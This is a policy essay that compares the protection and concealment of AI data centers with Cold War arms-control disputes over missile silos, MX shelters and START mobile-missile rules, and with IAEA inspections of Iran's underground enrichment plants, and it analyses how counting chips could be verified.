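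Even the faster network is affordable. At Epoch AI's prices, a 2,000 km ring with enough fiber and switches would cost about $110 million, most of it for digging, or about 1.4 percent of the $7.6 billion that 200 MW of AI data centers would cost. But five hits spread around a simple ring could split the 15 surviving sites into five groups that cannot reach one another, so the owner would need extra links across the ring.

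The owner would also pay for 20 sets of guards, permits and repair crews. With data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model, so thieves could steal it from any of the 20. If all the sites run the same control software, one cyberattack might stop them all at once.

### Protection that works without secrecy

A protective measure makes military sense even for an owner with no motive to hide the site if it would still help against an attacker who knew the exact location. Hardening meets this test, because a wall around a transformer works just as well if the owner publishes the address.

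Burial also protects a site after its details are disclosed, at least for the chips. Lefdal's operator has shown journalists around its halls and described its cooling system, and the rock overhead still provides the same protection. The military case for burial is strongest where a state fears cruise missiles, has a mine near cold water and also protects the power lines and water intakes. It is weak for a gigawatt site, which would need several times Lefdal's planned space and a correspondingly large flow of water or air.

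The 75 percent survival figure for dispersal already assumes that the attacker can find all 20 sites. Companies may also disperse for civilian reasons. Epoch AI notes that US requests to connect loads above 200 MW to the grid take more than 55 months, and that spare power is often available in smaller amounts at different places. But it expects companies that disperse for such reasons to build sites of hundreds of megawatts or more, rather than 10 MW each.

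How far a state should split up its chips to protect them depends partly on how much the split hurts training. Epoch AI reports that training at eight sites instead of one with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that trend holds for other numbers of sites, the divisor grows roughly as the number of sites to the power 0.195. The table applies this to 200 MW after five successful hits.

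| Sites before the attack | Power left | Single site that could train as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 MW | 73 MW |
| 20 | 150 MW | 88 MW |
| 40 | 175 MW | 87 MW |
| 100 | 190 MW | 78 MW |

On these assumptions the best number of sites is about 26, or roughly five for every hit the owner expects, so a state expecting 20 hits could justify about 100. Splitting the chips further saves more of them but makes the survivors less useful for training. The assumed trend may be too pessimistic, because Douillard and colleagues found little or no loss with eight groups and only a slight loss with 16. Sites that only answer requests have no such loss.

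A state could therefore have many sites in good faith. But the military case for dispersal is much weaker if the state divides its chips among a thousand or more small sites and doesn't face an attack on anything like that scale. Epoch AI sees little advantage in data centers that small, "except perhaps for concealing them."

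## Protection and concealment under the SALT agreements

Missile silos raised a similar problem in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted their own silos to survive an attack and wanted to count the other's by satellite. The rules they negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) allowed both countries to strengthen silos but not to deliberately hide them. This distinction soon became hard to apply because American crews were covering silos with shelters while strengthening them.

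### What the 1972 agreement limited

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years, and both governments said they would keep observing it after it expired. On land, the launcher for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was usually a silo, a concrete-lined shaft with a heavy door.

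The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could find a silo more easily than a missile, according to Sidney Graybeal's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal took part in the talks and then became the first American official in charge of compliance disputes. The same volume contains a July 1979 State Department report on the two sides' complaints against each other.

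These provisions governed silos:

- **Article I:** Neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs after 1 July 1972. Each could finish those already under construction.
- **Article II:** Neither side could convert a launcher for a light or older ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM.
- **Article IV:** Both sides could modernize and replace their missiles and launchers, subject to the other provisions.
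- **Agreed statement on silo size:** Modernization could not "significantly" increase a silo's dimensions. The heads of the two delegations agreed that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent.
- **Article V:** Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means and would not interfere with the other's satellites. Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The article exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

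Article III dealt with submarines. Mobile land-based launchers stayed outside the agreement, although the United States had wanted to ban them.

The agreement did not list any silos or state how many each side had. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) puts the frozen totals at about 1,618 Soviet and 1,054 American launchers, and notes that the Soviet figure came from US intelligence because Moscow had supplied no data. Because there were no declared sites to compare with satellite pictures and no inspectors to send, the pictures were the main evidence of compliance, and a state that covered a silo removed that evidence.

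### How the agreement allowed hardening

The agreement did not mention hardening. A state could harden its silos because Article IV allowed modernization and no other provision limited the thickness of a silo's walls, the weight of its door or the strength of the springs that cushioned the missile.

The United States had a strong reason to use this freedom. According to a Department of Defense history, newer Soviet missiles with heavier payloads and better accuracy were becoming a threat to Minuteman, the main American ICBM. The Soviet Union was also hardening its own launch-control posts. The State Department's account records no complaint by either side that hardening itself broke the agreement.

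Hardening silos was also consistent with a stated American aim. On 9 May 1972 the US delegation said that later talks should reduce threats to the survivability of both sides' retaliatory forces, though this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

The limit on silo size was a substitute for a cap on the volume of the missiles themselves, which the Americans had wanted and the Soviet delegation refused. According to a record at the Ford Library, Henry Kissinger said in a White House meeting in March 1975 that the two sides had never agreed on what a heavy ICBM was. He also recalled that Brezhnev had at one point agreed to allow no increase in silo dimensions.

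Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the limit on silo size prevented the Soviets from putting the SS-9, their largest missile, into a silo built for the smaller SS-11. They could still replace the SS-11 with a missile of intermediate size, and they soon installed the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, compared with 69 for the SS-11. Even so, the Heritage Foundation acknowledged that US intelligence had found no silo enlarged beyond the permitted 10 to 15 percent.

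The permitted increase was itself ambiguous. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on the square of its diameter:

volume = π × (diameter ÷ 2)² × depth

If a state increased only the depth by 15 percent, the volume would also rise by 15 percent. If it increased only the diameter by 15 percent, the volume would rise by 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and if it increased both, by 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the talks had allowed the full increase in only one dimension, but the 1972 text does not include that restriction.

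SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), capped the increase in a silo's internal volume at 32 percent, whether a state widened the silo, deepened it or did both. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone raises the volume by about that much.

The treaty limited the "internal" space of a silo but not the concrete around it, so a state could harden the silo by thickening its walls outward as much as it liked. Extra room inside could hold either better shock absorbers or a bigger missile. An observer could not easily tell which a state intended, so the negotiators limited the room for both.

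### The shelters over Minuteman silos

American crews had put shelters over Minuteman silos since 1962 to keep out the weather during construction and modernization. Until 1972 the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square meters). From 1973, the crews used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters) for modernization and hardening work.

Between four and twelve of the new shelters were in place at any time. Each stayed over a silo for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather. Twelve shelters would have covered only about 1 percent of American ICBM launchers at a time, but crews moved them from silo to silo. In constant use, the shelters would have covered between 50 and 440 silos a year. Over several years, they could have hidden a large part of the force, each silo during the weeks when crews were rebuilding it.

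The changes satellites had to detect were also small. A Minuteman silo is about 3.7 meters across, so a 15 percent increase in diameter is roughly 55 centimeters. Once the crews had finished and closed the silo door, much of the evidence would have been underground.

The Soviet Union complained about the shelters in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the two governments had set up in December 1972 to discuss compliance. It argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment under Article V and that the United States should stop using them. The United States replied that the shelters were strictly for protection from the weather and that using them was therefore consistent with the agreement.

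There is some reason to discount Soviet complaints in general. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal on the commission, said the Soviets insisted on raising about as many compliance questions as the Americans did. Graybeal thought their question about abandoned Atlas and Titan silos was partly an attempt to match the number of American questions. But he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the shelters were a "real and legitimate" concern, and the only such concern the Soviets had raised. His view carries some weight because he had helped to defend the American side.

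In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification by national technical means. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The reduced shelters were still about twice the size of the largest ones from before 1973, and the Soviets said that they continued to hinder verification. The Americans answered that they had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do anything more.

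The dispute reopened in November 1978 for a different reason. The governments were by then negotiating SALT II, which would separately limit launchers for missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target (MIRVs). Minuteman III carried such warheads, but Minuteman II did not. The Soviets said that they had trouble telling the two kinds of silo apart and that the shelters made this worse.

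This time the Americans offered to give up the shelters, though they still maintained that the shelters had never been a means of concealment. They stopped using them in May 1979. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II the following month, and in an understanding attached to it the two sides agreed not to cover ICBM silos with any shelter that impeded verification by national technical means.

The outcome did not affect the right to harden silos. The Soviets had objected to the cover over the work, and the Americans could stop using it and still harden the silos. The Americans took at least two years to do so after both sides had accepted the principle.

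### The Soviet net and the launch-control silos

In early 1977, while defending their own shelters, the Americans made a very similar complaint about the Soviet Union. They had seen a large net over a test launcher that the Soviets were converting at a missile range. They argued that a net over a silo could hide a change in its dimensions and weaken confidence in the agreement. The Soviets said the provisions did not apply to this activity, but they later removed the net.

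The Soviet position had some basis in the text of the 1972 agreement. A separate statement on test launchers barred a significant increase in their number and allowed their conversion only for testing and training. The limit on silo dimensions did not mention test ranges, so the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it applied there. But a converted test silo might have shown early how the Soviets planned to rebuild their operational silos, whose dimensions the agreement did limit.

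The Heritage Foundation was not reassured when the Soviets removed the net, and suggested that they might have done so only because they had learned what they wanted from the tests. The timing alone cannot show whether they removed it for that reason or in response to a complaint, since it fits both explanations.

Another dispute began in 1973, when the United States discovered that the Soviets were building extra silos of an unfamiliar design, without any cover, at a number of launch sites. The Heritage Foundation puts the number of silos at about 150. They were cylindrical and reportedly had doors that could be blown off and suspension equipment like that of a launcher. If the Soviets meant them for missiles, they were breaking Article I and adding about 9 percent to their force.

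The Soviets said the silos were hardened launch-control posts. The Americans discussed the matter with them and gathered more intelligence, then accepted the explanation and closed the case in early 1977, though they continued to watch the sites.

American satellites had easily found the silos, but their use was uncertain, partly because they were hardened. A control post built to survive the same attack as a missile needs much of the same protection, including a deep shaft, a strong door and a way to absorb shock. A launcher disguised as a control post would have had these features too.

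The Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviets would try to install 150 illegal missiles in plain view. It worried more that they could later convert the silos with little warning. It also noted that the official American account did not say whether the Soviets had dismantled their older control posts. The omission mattered because a state that moves its control rooms into new silos should have less use for the old ones, so the Soviet explanation would have been harder to believe if both sets had remained in service.

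### Three readings of "deliberate concealment"

Article V forbade deliberate measures that impeded satellite verification of compliance with the agreement. Each of these three conditions (intent, effect on verification, and relevance to compliance) suggests a different way to decide when protection becomes concealment.

On the purpose reading, a cover is concealment if its owner put it up to hide something. The Americans defended their shelters on this ground. In an agreed statement attached to SALT II, the two sides later defined deliberate concealment as measures taken "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This reading protects a state that has a legitimate reason to cover a site. But satellite images don't show why a shelter was built, so a state that wanted to enlarge its silos secretly could put up the same shelters and give the same explanation.

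Under the effect reading, a cover counts as concealment if it prevents the other side from seeing what it needs to see, whatever the motive. The Soviets relied on this reading when they said that the smaller shelters still hindered them. This reading is easier to apply, because an analyst can tell whether a silo is visible in a picture. Taken by itself, though, it would forbid too much, including silo doors, which hide what is beneath them but which nobody proposed to ban.

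On the limit reading, a cover is concealment only if it hides something relevant to a limit in the agreement. A silo door is acceptable under a limit on the number of launchers, because the silo counts as a launcher whether or not it contains a missile. The State Department applied this reasoning to Soviet encoding of radio signals from missile tests. It held that encoding would violate Article V if it impeded verification of a provision, and judged that the Soviet encoding had not.

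The table applies the three readings to the cases under the 1972 agreement.

| Measure | Purpose reading | Effect reading | Limit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker silo walls | Allowed | Allowed if the silo stays visible | Allowed; no limit on walls |
| Minuteman shelters | Allowed if the American explanation was true | Forbidden | Forbidden if they hid changes in silo size |
| Net over the test launcher | Depends on the Soviet motive | Forbidden | Depends on whether the size limit covered test launchers |
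| Launch-control silos | Allowed if the Soviet explanation was true | Unclear; silos visible but contents hidden | Suspect until the Soviets showed that they were not launchers |

The limit reading best explains how the shelter dispute developed. The shelters could hide both the size of a silo and the type of missile crews were loading into it. The 1972 agreement limited silo size but set no separate limit on missiles with MIRVs. SALT II would have allowed each side no more than 820 ICBM launchers for such missiles, so the type of missile became important too. The Soviets had a new ground for complaint about the shelters in 1978, even though the Americans were using them for the same reason as before.

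A harmless roof over a data center's cooling fans could become a problem in the same way if the parties later limited electricity use and relied on satellites to estimate it.

The limit reading also has weaknesses. It requires the parties to agree on what each limit covers, which they failed to do over the Soviet net. It is also hard to apply when one cover hides both things a state may keep private and things it has promised to limit. The Minuteman shelters did this, since the crews under them were lawfully hardening silos whose size was subject to a limit.

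Strictly read, Article V required all three elements at once, so a state could answer any complaint by denying that it meant to hide anything. The SALT II negotiators kept this rule but added a narrower one, which applied regardless of intent, for shelters over ICBM silos. They also authorized the Standing Consultative Commission to consider "unintended impeding of verification". A government could then object to a shelter without accusing the other side of cheating. This was useful because, as Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, governments tolerate blunt questions in private much better than public charges of dishonesty.

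SALT II also made clear that the concealment rule applied to testing, which answered at least part of the Soviet argument about the net. It required each side to keep the other informed of its launcher numbers through an agreed database, so satellite pictures would no longer have been the only starting point for a count.

SALT II never entered into force, so none of these provisions became binding. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its ratification vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty was still unratified in 1983 (Pringle, *Reagan’s accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*). The shelter rule is therefore evidence of what the two governments were willing to accept and what the Americans had already begun to do, but not of how well such a rule works over time.

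### The case that the rules were too loose

Critics did not think that private discussions and voluntary changes made up for weak wording. The Heritage Foundation most strongly criticized the exemption for current construction practices, which it said "virtually invites circumvention". It cited reports that the Soviets had put canvas and planks over parts of a yard for missile submarines at Severomorsk, in the far northwest, and had used similar covers at Khabarovsk in the east. The Soviets replied that they had covered such work areas long before 1972.

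The Americans had anticipated the problem. Six days before the signing, their delegation stressed that Article V was important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. But this was a unilateral statement, and Graybeal later warned senators that such statements did not bind the Soviets and that Soviet silence was not consent.

The exemption was weak because the parties never listed the practices it covered. Without a dated record, either side could claim that a new cover was an existing practice. The exemption might have protected the small shelters that American crews were using in 1972, but it is much harder to argue that it protected the far larger ones they introduced the next year. The negotiators nevertheless repeated it in the same words in SALT II.

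The critics also found the official account of Soviet behavior too reassuring. The State Department said that concealment around Soviet strategic weapons had increased substantially during 1974 but had not prevented verification. After the Americans raised the matter, the department concluded in early 1975 that there was no longer an expanding pattern of concealment. The Heritage Foundation asked whether this meant that some concealment was continuing, a possibility the department's wording left open.

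Its own proposal was to shift the burden of proof to the state that covered something, which would have to show that it was hiding only lawful activity. A state could then no longer defend a cover simply by saying it was for the weather. But without inspectors, a state could hardly prove what was under a roof except by taking the roof off. In practice the proposal would have come close to the effect reading, and the United States would have had to give up its own shelters much sooner.

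Graybeal thought the Americans had been "smart" not to define deliberate concealment in detail, because the Soviets could have designed around an exact definition. Such a definition might also have revealed which signals American intelligence depended on. General language left the Americans more room to challenge later Soviet actions, but it also left the Soviets room to challenge American ones, as the shelter dispute showed.

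Graybeal said he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves. The Soviets had clearly missed a four-month deadline for dismantling old launchers, but the commission had set that deadline in separate procedures. Buchheim said that in every case, either the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had removed the concern.

Both men had run the process they were praising, and their record of settled complaints could include only what American intelligence had noticed. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz on this point: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The American discovery of the 150 silos is good evidence that the Soviets would have struggled to build a large missile field unseen, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have struggled to hide smaller projects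 or work that began under an existing roof.

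## Mobile missiles and multiple shelters

A hardened silo protects its missile even when the attacker knows where it is. In the 1970s, Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to threaten silos anyway, so American planners looked for ways to hide their missiles' locations. This secrecy complicates arms agreements, because a state that can hide where its missiles are may also be able to hide how many it has.

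### From a proposed ban to an American plan

During SALT I, the United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for land-based ICBMs. A silo doesn't move, so an analyst can count it once and check on it later. If satellite photographs show a mobile launcher in one forest on Monday and one in another on Friday, the analyst cannot tell whether there are one or two launchers.

On 20 May 1972, six days before the two sides signed the *Interim Agreement*, the US delegation withdrew its proposal to ban mobile launchers so that the talks could finish. It added, in a statement that did not bind the Soviets, that it would consider any deployment of mobile launchers while the agreement lasted "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement".

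The SALT II protocol would have barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers until the end of 1981. After that, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* would have counted mobile launchers toward the same limits as silos unless the parties agreed to keep them banned. The treaty prohibited mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs altogether.

By then the United States wanted mobile missiles of its own. It was developing a large new missile called the MX, and in September 1979 the Carter administration announced that the Air Force would move the missiles among a much larger number of shelters.

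### The arithmetic of 4,600 shelters

*The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019) describes a plan for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The shelters would form 200 clusters, with 23 shelters for each missile. They would be about a mile apart and strong enough that one warhead could destroy only one of them.

Suppose the Soviets destroyed half the shelters without knowing which ones held missiles:

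expected survivors = 200 × (1 − 2,300 ÷ 4,600) = 100 missiles

The Soviets would have used 2,300 warheads to destroy 100 of the 200 missiles, or 23 warheads for each missile destroyed. If the 200 missiles had been in ordinary silos, 200 accurate warheads might have destroyed them all. On average, 100 missiles would have survived, and the actual number would usually have been between 86 and 114. If 15 percent of the Soviet warheads had failed, about 115 missiles would have survived. SALT II would have allowed up to ten warheads on each missile, so 100 surviving missiles could have carried 1,000.

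These results depend on secrecy. If the Soviets had learned the positions of half the missiles, they could have aimed 100 warheads at those and the other 2,200 at the 2,300 shelters in the remaining clusters, leaving only about four missiles. A missile whose position has leaked is little safer than one in a silo, whereas a concrete wall that turns out weaker than expected still absorbs some of the blast.

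The plan also needed a limit on Soviet warheads. SALT II would have let the Soviets keep 308 heavy missiles with up to ten warheads each. Those 3,080 warheads could have destroyed two-thirds of the shelters and left about 66 American missiles. If the Soviets had added more warheads, the United States would have had to build more shelters.

### Counting missiles without locating them

The 4,600 shelters could have held 4,600 missiles. If each shelter had counted as a launcher, the plan would have broken SALT II's cap of 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs and its ban on new fixed launchers. The Americans therefore treated the equipment that moved with the missile as the launcher, and they had to convince the Soviets that only 200 of these launchers existed.

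The procedure was to work like this:

1. Crews would assemble each missile and its launcher in the open, slowly enough for satellites to count them.
2. They would drive the missile along a special road to its cluster, put no other missile there, and close the road with a barrier.
3. Inside the cluster, they would move the missile among the 23 shelters without showing which one held it.
4. From time to time they would open viewing ports in the shelter roofs, so that Soviet satellites could look for extra missiles.

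Opening the ports would have shown the Soviets where the missile was. Even if the crew had kept one port closed, the Soviets could have seen that the other 22 shelters were empty and inferred that the missile was in the last one. The crew would then have had to move the missile again under cover. Opening one cluster at a time would have exposed only one missile in 200, and only until the crew moved it.

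The planners chose horizontal shelters, which allowed faster moves and suited SALT verification, although according to Sevin vertical ones would have been harder and slightly cheaper. The designers put verification ports in the roofs because they assumed that the Soviets would never agree to on-site inspections. Engineers never fully settled whether these openings in the roof structure made the shelters easier to destroy.

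SALT II limited the number of missiles but not their location within a cluster. If "deliberate concealment" means hiding only what the treaty limits, the shelters, unlike the covers over the Minuteman silos, were acceptable as long as the Soviets could trust the missile count.

### Objections to the shelter plan

A 1980 Pentagon review of 30 basing concepts found no drawbacks to the plan, but senators from the two states identified several in hearings published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980). The projected cost of basing, excluding the missiles, had reached as much as $20 billion, which is $100 million per missile or about $4.3 million per shelter.

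The Air Force described the plan as the largest public works project in history. It would have fenced off only 65 to 85 square kilometers, but the clusters would have spread across about 21,000. Nevada was to take more than 70 percent of the system. One of its senators, Paul Laxalt, asked where the water would come from and said the construction workers alone would make up the state's third-largest city.

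Laxalt supported the missile, so his military doubts were more than a local complaint. He feared that a Soviet intelligence breakthrough could make the shelters obsolete before the Air Force finished them. The arithmetic supports his concern, since a leak of half the positions would have removed nearly all the protection.

The count was also open to doubt, because an open port shows only that a shelter is empty at that moment. If the United States had hidden 20 extra missiles, one in each of 20 clusters, and the Soviets had chosen 20 clusters at random to open, they would have had about an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one extra. This estimate assumes that the crews could not have moved the extras out first. It also leaves out any missiles stored in a warehouse elsewhere for later use in some of the 4,400 empty shelters.

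SALT II addressed part of this problem by barring both sides from storing more than one missile per launcher at launch sites and from developing rapid-reload systems. But each side still had to detect the other's spares. The Americans would also have had to trust the same arrangement in the Soviet Union, where a large secret program was much less likely to reach the newspapers.

Ronald Reagan cancelled the shelters after taking office in 1981. Sevin lists concerns about keeping the positions secret, predicting Soviet forces and harming the environment. Starting in 1986, the Air Force put 50 of the missiles, by then called Peacekeepers, into existing Minuteman silos. Neither side tested the counting procedure on a working system.

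### How START handled mobile missiles

The Soviet Union meanwhile deployed mobile ICBMs on trucks and trains. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, accepted them and regulated where they could stay when they were not on the move. The main rules for trucks, from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, were as follows:

- **Production:** Each side could permanently monitor the other's factories for mobile ICBMs. Every such missile carried a unique identifier.
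- **Home bases:** Launchers belonged in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. The garages could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared for that area.
- **Movement:** Launchers could leave for routine movements, relocation to another base or dispersal. The owner had to complete a relocation within 25 days.
- **Spares:** Each side could have no more than 250 mobile ICBMs and 110 mobile launchers outside its deployed force.
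- **Open display:** On request, the owner had to open the garage roofs and move the launchers outside, or at least halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it.

Each side could make seven display requests a year for road-mobile launchers, trains and bombers combined. One request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers. A state with undeclared launchers at a base would have had to move them out within 12 hours, while satellites might be overhead.

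The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* also required notices of changes to include the coordinates of affected facilities and deployment areas. Each side therefore knew where the other's launchers were based, although both agreed not to publish the coordinates.

Launchers in their restricted areas were easy to count and probably easy to destroy, since a single warhead could devastate much of a restricted area. They were safer once they had moved out into the surrounding deployment area, which could cover up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. If one warhead destroyed every launcher within 5 kilometers, an attacker would need about 1,600 warheads to cover an area of that size, even with no overlap between the blasts.

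START also allowed a state in a crisis to disperse its forces for as long as it liked and to suspend displays, inspections and most notices while it did so. The right to inspect resumed four days after the state announced that the dispersal was over, and the other side could then make two extra display requests within 30 days. The relevant article did not list the permanent monitoring of factories among the rights a state could suspend, so a state could hide every launcher without ending the check on new production.

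### Cover that the treaties allowed

START's general rule on concealment was stricter than the one in SALT. It dropped the word "deliberate" and banned any concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, so a government could complain about a cover without showing what its owner intended. START also dropped SALT's exemption for current construction practices, an exemption that critics had attacked in the 1970s.

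The negotiators replaced it with a different exemption, under which each side could still cover or hide its missiles at their bases and in deployment areas, and put up environmental shelters, which protect weapons from the weather. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, repeated this exemption but left out deployment areas. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American government commentary, explains that banning such covers "would disrupt normal operations".

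START let an owner keep a launcher under a garage roof on an ordinary day because the owner had to open the roof when the other side asked to look. Launchers on display had to stand "in open view without using concealment measures", and inspectors could visit the bases. SALT II would have forbidden any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, and these requirements made START less of a retreat from that rule than it appears.

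The exemption therefore depends on the access that accompanies it. New START relied on inspections in place of START's open displays. Those inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but the exemption for covers stayed in the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the parties extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. It allowed only one extension, so it ended in February 2026.

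### Basing methods the treaties banned

Negotiators agreed to ban some kinds of basing instead of trying to devise a way to count the launchers. SALT II would have banned launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles on the ocean floor and on the beds of lakes and other inland waters. The ban would have covered both fixed launchers and those that crawled along the bottom, and it would have applied to development and testing as well as deployment.

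A 1971 treaty already banned nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. SALT II also banned launchers on the seabed closer to shore, where a state could most easily have hidden them in its own waters. START kept the ban and extended it to production and to launchers tethered to the bottom.

A launcher at the bottom of a lake would have been hard to find and count. The ban also did not require either side to scrap anything or give up a force it relied on. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's commentary on START, places seabed launchers among "relatively exotic" arms that did not yet exist.

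Missile submarines are also hard to find at sea, but both SALT and START allowed them. Satellites can see the submarines in shipyards and ports. START counted a submarine's launchers from the day the vessel first entered the water.

START banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. The American commentary explains that a state could have used such tunnels to evade inspections of how many warheads its missiles carried. Three such tunnels had once been under construction in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets promised not to let vessels of any size into them. Silos remained legal, though also underground, because the other side could still count them and inspect their missiles.

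| Basing method | Can the other side locate each weapon? | How could it count them? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX shelters | Only to within 23 shelters | Open assembly, one missile per cluster, viewing ports | Planned, then cancelled |
| Road-mobile missiles | At home, but not when dispersed | Factory monitoring, identifiers, displays, inspections | Allowed by START |
| Missile submarines | In port, but not at sea | Satellite images of shipyards and ports | Allowed by SALT and START |
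| Seabed launchers | No | No reliable method | Banned by SALT II and START |

A general ban on buried data centers would be harder to negotiate than the seabed ban, because companies already run data centers in mines and old bunkers, and Russian officials want more of them. A ban on burying very large AI data centers would be closer to the seabed case, since nobody is known to have built a gigawatt site underground.

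### Hidden position and hidden quantity for chips

A state can hide where its weapons are without hiding how many it has, provided that the weapons stay within known boundaries and the other side can count them elsewhere. MX missiles would have been hidden within clusters of shelters and counted at the assembly site. Truck-mounted missiles could be anywhere in their deployment area, but were counted at factories, garages and bases.

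Chips are much easier to move than missiles. A truck can carry several server racks of 72 GPUs each. But chips need power and cooling to do useful work, while a missile can sit in a forest with little support. To hide its chips the way the MX plan would have hidden missiles, a state would need several fully equipped halls for each one it filled with chips.

At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and networking for a 100 MW cluster cost about $2.6 billion and the building, land and utilities about $1.2 billion. Hiding the cluster among four full-size halls would mean building three extra halls for $3.6 billion, more than the cost of the equipment they would protect.

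The owner would also need to hide which hall was working. If only one had its fans running, an attacker could identify it from above. Running heaters in the three empty halls would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $130 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would need a 400 MW power supply for 100 MW of chips, not counting cooling.

Spreading the chips gives the same average protection for less money. The owner could put 25 MW in each of four smaller halls and make all four locations public.

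| Arrangement | One hit on a random hall | One hit if the attacker knows where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in one of four halls | 25 percent chance of losing everything | Everything lost |
| A quarter of the chips in each hall | 25 percent lost | 25 percent lost |

The military case for keeping positions secret is weaker for chips than it was for MX missiles, because a company can divide its chips among sites, while the Air Force could not divide a missile among 23 shelters. Hiding the chips' position mainly makes sense for work that performs much worse when split across sites, as some training does.

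Hiding the location of chips would also interfere with counting them more than hiding MX missiles would have. The Soviets could have counted the missiles at the assembly site without looking into the shelters, but a satellite analyst would use the same cooling equipment to estimate both where the chips are and how many there are. An analyst who saw fans running at four halls would infer 400 MW of chips when the state had only 100 MW. Under a cap on chips, the heaters that misled an attacker would also make the state appear to exceed the cap, and it would have to let inspectors in to show that it had complied.

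The distinction is stronger if the count does not depend on satellites. Few factories make the chips, so inspectors could record serial numbers there and check them later, much as START used identifiers. A single unlisted chip in a data center would then be evidence of a violation, whichever hall it was in. But START limited spare mobile missiles to 250, while Colossus 2 alone has nearly 600,000 chips. Inspectors would also have to account for millions of chips that companies bought before any agreement.

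Chips in storage would be the hardest to count because they use no power and give off no heat. At Colossus 2's ratio of about 2 kW per chip, 5,000 chips need about 10 MW when running, but switched off they would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A state could keep them for breakout, a rush to complete forbidden work before other states can stop it. It would still need a hall with power and cooling to run them, so an empty hall of this kind would resemble an empty MX shelter. An agreement could therefore limit powered hall space as well as chips, as START limited garage space.

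START's crisis rule would work poorly for data centers. Counting launchers before and after a dispersal was enough because hiding a launcher in a forest for a month does not add to its owner's arsenal. But if a state suspended inspections of a data center for 30 days, it could use the chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors could still find every chip in place when they returned.

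## Fordow and other declared underground nuclear sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, began working inside underground plants in Iran in 2003. One of them, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom, under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. Iran built it without telling the agency, declared it in September 2009 and then let inspectors in for more than fifteen years. American bombers struck it in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned since.

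### How inspectors check an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which are piped together in groups called cascades. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, while weapons usually use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so inspectors have to check how the operator is using them.

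The operator first describes the plant's layout, equipment and capacity in a questionnaire. Inspectors then carry out design information verification, checking that the plant matches its declared design and has no hidden rooms or equipment. Between visits, cameras record what moves, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container or valve. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of microscopic particles.

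Finally, inspectors weigh the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) gives the figures for almost a year of work at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, whose halls are also underground:

10,412 kg fed in − 814 kg enriched − 9,080 kg depleted or dumped = 518 kg still in the plant

The agency attributed the 518 kg, about 5 percent of the total, mainly to gas held in cold traps, which freeze uranium out of the pipes. It could judge this explanation plausible because it knew the plant's design, without which inspectors could not have told normal leftover material from a theft.

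The particles from Natanz were enriched to 4.4 percent at most, within the declared limit of 5 percent. The agency reported these results in mid-November for samples taken up to mid-August, so sampling may not reveal a violation until months after it happens. Unannounced visits help inspectors detect violations sooner, and they had made 31 such visits to Natanz since March 2007. None of these methods requires a view of the plant from above.

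### When Iran had to declare Fordow

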